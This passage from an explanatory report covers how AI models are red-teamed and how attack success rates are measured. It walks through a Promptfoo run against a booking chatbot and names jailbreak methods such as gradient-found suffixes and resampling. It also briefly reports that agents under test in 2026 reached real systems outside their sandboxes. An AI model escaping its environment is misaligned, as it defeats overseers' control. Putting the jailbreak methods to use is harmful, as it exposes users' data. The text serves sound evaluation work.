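With 30,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, this is 95%, even though no single query is particularly dangerous.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

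Some of the other forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on them may release an unsafe model.

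The test and the simulated deployment always drew on the same set of machine-written queries. Real users may ask in other languages, change their approach after a refusal, or use a trick that appeared online last week. If the evaluation lacks a dangerous type of query, the ten highest scores won't reflect it, and the forecast will be too low for the same reason as the importance-sampling estimate that missed half the failures.

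### Evaluations built from production traffic

Developers can reduce the mismatch between test queries and real use by taking the queries from past conversations. They sample stored conversations that they have permission to use, remove personal details and delete the old model's last reply. The new model then writes its own reply, and a judge checks it. Because the queries come from real use, the share of bad replies estimates the failure rate without importance weights. Real conversations also give the new model fewer signs that it is being tested.

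Rare failures remain hard to find this way. By the 3/*p* rule, a developer needs about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one in a million conversations. Even Slater's GPT-4o judge, with its 4% false alarm rate, would raise about 120,000 false alarms on that many conversations. Measuring elicitation probabilities on a sample of production queries could reveal more about each query, but still wouldn't cover future kinds of use. Jones and colleagues similarly note that beta-test data can make an evaluation more realistic but can't account for changes over time.

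Replaying conversations works less well for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. If the new agent runs a different command than the old one did, the logs contain no result for it. Recordings also can't show what the new agent would do with access that the old one never had. This matters because in 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments. A test that scores only whether the agent completes its task can't detect such a failure. To look for it, developers must first list escape as a hazard. They then have to define any contact with an outside system as a failure, monitor the agent's connections, and try to find ways out of the environment themselves, as Gray Swan does before its contests.

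## Commercial platforms and the evidence for their claims

Companies that don't want to build such tests can buy them or use free software. Most products use methods that researchers developed, and add connections to common systems, a library of ready-made tests, and reports that managers and auditors can read.

### What the products generate

Robust Intelligence, Advai and GuardAI became known for testing the robustness of ordinary predictive models, mainly image classifiers and, in Robust Intelligence's case, models for tabular data. Customers train these models themselves for tasks such as recognising objects in camera images or scoring loan applications. The platforms blur, rotate or darken images, or search for a small alteration that changes the model's output, as a projected-gradient attack does. For tabular data, they change the values in a row, which requires restrictions like URET's.

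Applied Intuition and Foretellix sell driving simulation to carmakers and developers of automated vehicles. Foretellix's software generates many concrete versions of a scenario template and records which combinations of values the tests have covered. The approach comes from chip design, where engineers have long checked circuits with random but constrained inputs. Its coverage figures are easier to interpret than neuron coverage because an engineer can judge whether a gap such as "no cut-ins at night in rain" matters. But the figures measure coverage only of the values that somebody listed. Applied Intuition's tools can also replay recorded drives with new software. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded movements of other vehicles no longer match the situation, so the simulator has to make those vehicles react.

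The most crowded part of the market is the testing of language models and the agents built on them. Promptfoo, Mindgard, SPLX, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode all work in it. Two of the best-known free tools come from large companies: garak from Nvidia and PyRIT from Microsoft. They use the arrangement of Perez and colleagues, with a generator, a target and a judge, but differ in how much of the work a language model does. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) describes three of them:

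| Tool | Attacks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| garak | More than 20 kinds, mainly jailbreaks from published research | Text matching |
| PyRIT | Written by an attacker model whose instructions the user can edit | Language model |
| Giskard | Nine kinds, some fixed and some written by a language model | Language model |

A fixed set of attacks takes little computation to run and is repeatable, but developers can train a model to resist those particular prompts. An attacker model can adapt its prompts to the target, though this takes more computation and makes the tests less predictable.

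### One run with Promptfoo

Suppose a travel company has built a chatbot that can look up and change bookings. Promptfoo's documentation describes a red-teaming run that would go roughly as follows:

1. **Connection.** The developer enters the chatbot's address and describes its purpose, for example that it helps customers change their own bookings and must never reveal anyone else's.
2. **Risk categories.** The developer chooses from a list of plugins, each of which covers one kind of failure. Four plausible choices are leaks of personal data, access to other customers' records, disclosure of the chatbot's hidden instructions, and actions it has no permission to take.
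3. **Generation.** A language model uses the description to write tests for each category. One might be "I'm travelling with my colleague Ana Novak. Which seat did she book?" With five tests per category, there are 20. The developer can add strategies that deliver the same tests differently, such as encoding the text or having an attacker model reword a request after each refusal. Two strategies add 40 tests, for a total of 60.
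4. **Judging.** Promptfoo sends the tests to the chatbot. A language model then grades each reply, using the description of the chatbot's purpose and instructions for that risk.
5. **Report.** The developer sees the failures sorted by category and severity, and can read each conversation.
6. **Repetition.** Promptfoo keeps the tests in a file, and the developer can run them again on every release.

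The stored tests check only for old failures, so the developer should also generate new tests after any change to the model or its instructions. The software developer Deschryver warns in *Testing AI prompts and comparing models with promptfoo* that even small changes to a prompt can cause regressions that are hard to notice without systematic tests.

His guide covers Promptfoo's ordinary quality tests, which can use either a language model or explicit rules to check a reply. He recommends starting with rules because they always produce the same result for the same reply and are easy to debug. The travel company could plant a fictitious booking under another customer's name in its test database, then use a rule to check replies for the booking number. Any reply that contained the number would be a leak, regardless of its tone.

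Sixty tests are a small sample. By the 3/*p* rule, 60 randomly chosen conversations without a failure would rule out only failure rates of about 5% or more, and these tests weren't chosen at random.

### What the law requires

Some of the demand for these products comes from law. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate their models. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce such risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

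The article calls for state-of-the-art protocols and tools but does not specify a product, a number of attempts or a maximum attack success rate. The Act's introductory recitals allow testing by the developer's own staff or by independent outsiders. Two developers could therefore both comply by running tests of very different difficulty.

Article 55 can't explain most of the market, since only a few companies train such large models and they have their own red teams. Most buyers build a chatbot or agent on somebody else's model, or train a small classifier. If they use it for a purpose that the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding on loans or job applications, Article 15 will matter more to them. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and mentions protection against adversarial examples. A separate EU regulation from 2022, on approving fully automated vehicles,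 accepts simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible.

Vendors also sell their reports as a way to satisfy regulators and auditors. OpenAI (2026) presented the purchase of Promptfoo partly in these terms, promising reports that help organisations document their tests and meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". Such a report can prove that a company ran certain tests on a certain date, but not that the tests could find the failures that matter.

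### Who owns the testing tools

Many of these companies began as independent start-ups, and larger firms have been buying them:

| Company | Buyer | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | Completed |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | Completed |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Subject to closing conditions when announced |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | Still open in early December 2026 |

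Anaconda, which distributes software for Python programmers, has reportedly bought Enkrypt AI as well.

The sums are small by the standards of the AI industry. Investors reportedly valued Promptfoo at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. The Wall Street Journal reported a price of $95 million for Dreadnode, according to TechCentral.ie's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9bn amid turbulent threat environment*.

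The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 3 November that it had signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode. It expects to complete the purchase in its fourth fiscal quarter, which ends on 31 January 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026). After CrowdStrike published its quarterly results in early December, the German stock-market report *CrowdStrike Aktie* still listed the deal as due to close in the current quarter.

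Three weeks after the Dreadnode announcement, CrowdStrike also agreed to buy Zscaler, which owns SPLX. That deal needs approval from regulators and Zscaler's shareholders. Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion* (2026) reports that it is expected to close in the second half of CrowdStrike's fiscal year 2028 (August 2027 to January 2028). If both purchases go through, CrowdStrike will own both SPLX and Dreadnode, which now compete.

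Ownership matters most when customers use a testing tool to choose between suppliers. Deschryver recommends Promptfoo for this because it can run the same tests on models from several vendors, including OpenAI. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents, and says it will continue the open-source project. Since the code is public, outsiders can inspect the tests and the rules. A language model's verdict is harder to inspect, and researchers have found that models can favour their own output. A company that compares OpenAI's models with a competitor's would be wise not to use an OpenAI model as the only judge.

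CrowdStrike, a security company, has a different incentive. It intends to turn Dreadnode's findings into policy recommendations for Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting agents in use, so a long list of failures could help it sell that product. A filter that blocks an attack doesn't fix the weakness in the model. Testers can distinguish the filter's protection from the model's own resistance by attacking the model with and without the filter. garak supports this for Nvidia's own filtering software, NeMo Guardrails.

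CrowdStrike also plans to use Dreadnode's test data to improve its security models. Customers who test confidential systems should therefore find out which conversations the company keeps. These incentives are a good reason to repeat important tests with a tool from another company, although they don't prove that an owner has changed a test result.

### One attempt or a hundred

Vendors and researchers often summarise a test as an attack success rate. This number means little unless they also say how many attempts the generator had. If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt works at least once in 63% of campaigns of 100 attempts. Two testers could therefore correctly report 1% and 63% for the same attack on the same target.

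Published research sometimes compares success rates that were measured in different ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with an old one. The paper examines an earlier comparison of two ways to make the chat model Llama 2 13B comply with harmful requests. Greedy coordinate gradient uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next word. The developers of generation exploitation reported a success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for the older greedy coordinate gradient.

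The gradient method improved its string over 500 steps but then got only one reply per request. Generation exploitation got 392 replies per request, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given the gradient method 392 attempts too, using strings from different steps of its search.

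They then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 replies to each request at every setting. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at almost all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choice more random as it increases.

An extreme example with ten requests shows how this is possible. At a low temperature, two requests might always succeed and the other eight never, so the success rate is 20% whether each request gets one reply or 49. At a high temperature, every reply to every request might have a 20% chance of success. The average success rate with one reply per request is still 20%, but with 49 replies, each request has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once. In the actual experiment, a higher temperature made many requests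 less likely to succeed, but it gave many others a small chance where they had practically none before.

The average rate for single attempts therefore doesn't determine the rate for a long campaign. To calculate that, a tester needs each request's probability of failure, which Jones and colleagues used in their forecasts. Which rate is more useful depends on who might cause the failure. The single-attempt rate is more useful for a customer who asks the travel chatbot one question, but a thief looking for other people's bookings can try many times, so the campaign rate is more useful there.

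### Asking the same question again

Repeating the unaltered request is also a good baseline for judging whether an elaborate attack adds anything. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and counted a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they sent their baseline, the unaltered request, only once.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, with a margin of four points, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that most of the methods did worse than repeating the original request.

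According to CrowdStrike, Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack strategies. A customer would learn more from the number of failures these strategies find that sending the plain requests equally often would miss.

### The choice of goals

The success rate also depends on what the attacker asks for. The same 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. When Chu and colleagues sent each request once without a jailbreak, 31% to 52% succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories the rate was above 80%. Either the models had very weak safeguards or many of the requests were harmless.

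Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were allowed. Yet Chu and colleagues had cited success rates above 80% in this category as a sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were vulnerable despite the policy.

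Harmless requests can easily dominate a result. If the target answers 10% of 50 dangerous requests and 90% of 50 harmless ones, the reported success rate is 50%. A model that refused everything would score better on this test, although it would be less useful and only slightly safer.

### A judge that treats two models differently

Two tests with the same goals and the same number of attempts can still give misleading results if the judge makes different mistakes on each model. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate *r* is then, on average:

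*r* = *t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The reported success rates are still 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge's true-positive rate *t* and false-positive rate *f* differ between them. For the first model *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16, while for the second *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30. The second model seems much less safe only because the judge is more likely to label its replies harmful.

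Such differences occur in practice. Researchers found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The attack method can also cause such errors, because strings of random-looking characters may confuse a target into writing nonsense, which some judges count as a success.

If testers know the judge's error rates for each model, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

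α = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the example, this gives 50% for both models. To measure *t* and *f*, people have to label a sample of replies for every model and, ideally, every attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each target. They also found that the definition of the success rate was often ambiguous and the code for calculating it was missing. Without detailed records of every attempt, readers can't correct the figures.

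CrowdStrike says that users of Dreadnode's platform can reclassify findings and change their severity, after which the dashboard recalculates its figures. People should be able to remove false alarms, but doing so changes the reported failure rate. If a team starts with 20 failures in 100 tests and reviewers dismiss eight of them, its rate falls from 20% to 12%, which can't be fairly compared with another team's unreviewed 20%.

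These objections apply to comparisons between rates. If the travel chatbot reveals a stranger's booking in a single conversation, that is a real failure whatever the success rate, and the company can fix it.

### What outsiders have measured

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* is one of the few comparisons of the tools themselves. It tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, and found them seriously unreliable at identifying which attacks had succeeded. The comparison dates from October 2024 and all four tools are updated often, so it is weak evidence of which one is best today.

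The tools are likely to disagree somewhat because they judge replies differently. Suppose a target complies with 10 of 100 attacks and refuses the other 90, using unusual wording in 15 of those refusals. A text-matching rule that counts every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success would report a 25% success rate. A language model used as a judge might miss two of the real successes and count two refusals as successes. It would report the correct rate of 10%, but its list of successful attacks would be wrong.

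According to the comparison of scanners, garak's reports list every prompt, reply and verdict, which lets users find such mistakes. PyRIT's judge outputs explanations for its decisions, and the tool includes a way to evaluate the judge. These features are more useful to a buyer than many attack types because they let the buyer check the results.

Vendors mostly publish figures that don't measure how many failures their tools find or miss. For example, OpenAI says that more than 25% of the Fortune 500 trust Promptfoo's tools, which is evidence of demand and probably of ease of use. Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026) points out that the integrations CrowdStrike announced are company plans, not independent evidence that the products work.

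A buyer can gather better evidence with a small trial. The travel company could prepare a copy of its chatbot with ten known flaws, such as revealing a booking when a customer claims to be a travel agent, and give each vendor the same access, budget and time. It would then count the known flaws each platform found, the other reported failures that were real, and the hours the company's own staff spent sorting those reports. As with AuditBench, the results would be useful mainly for comparing the platforms.
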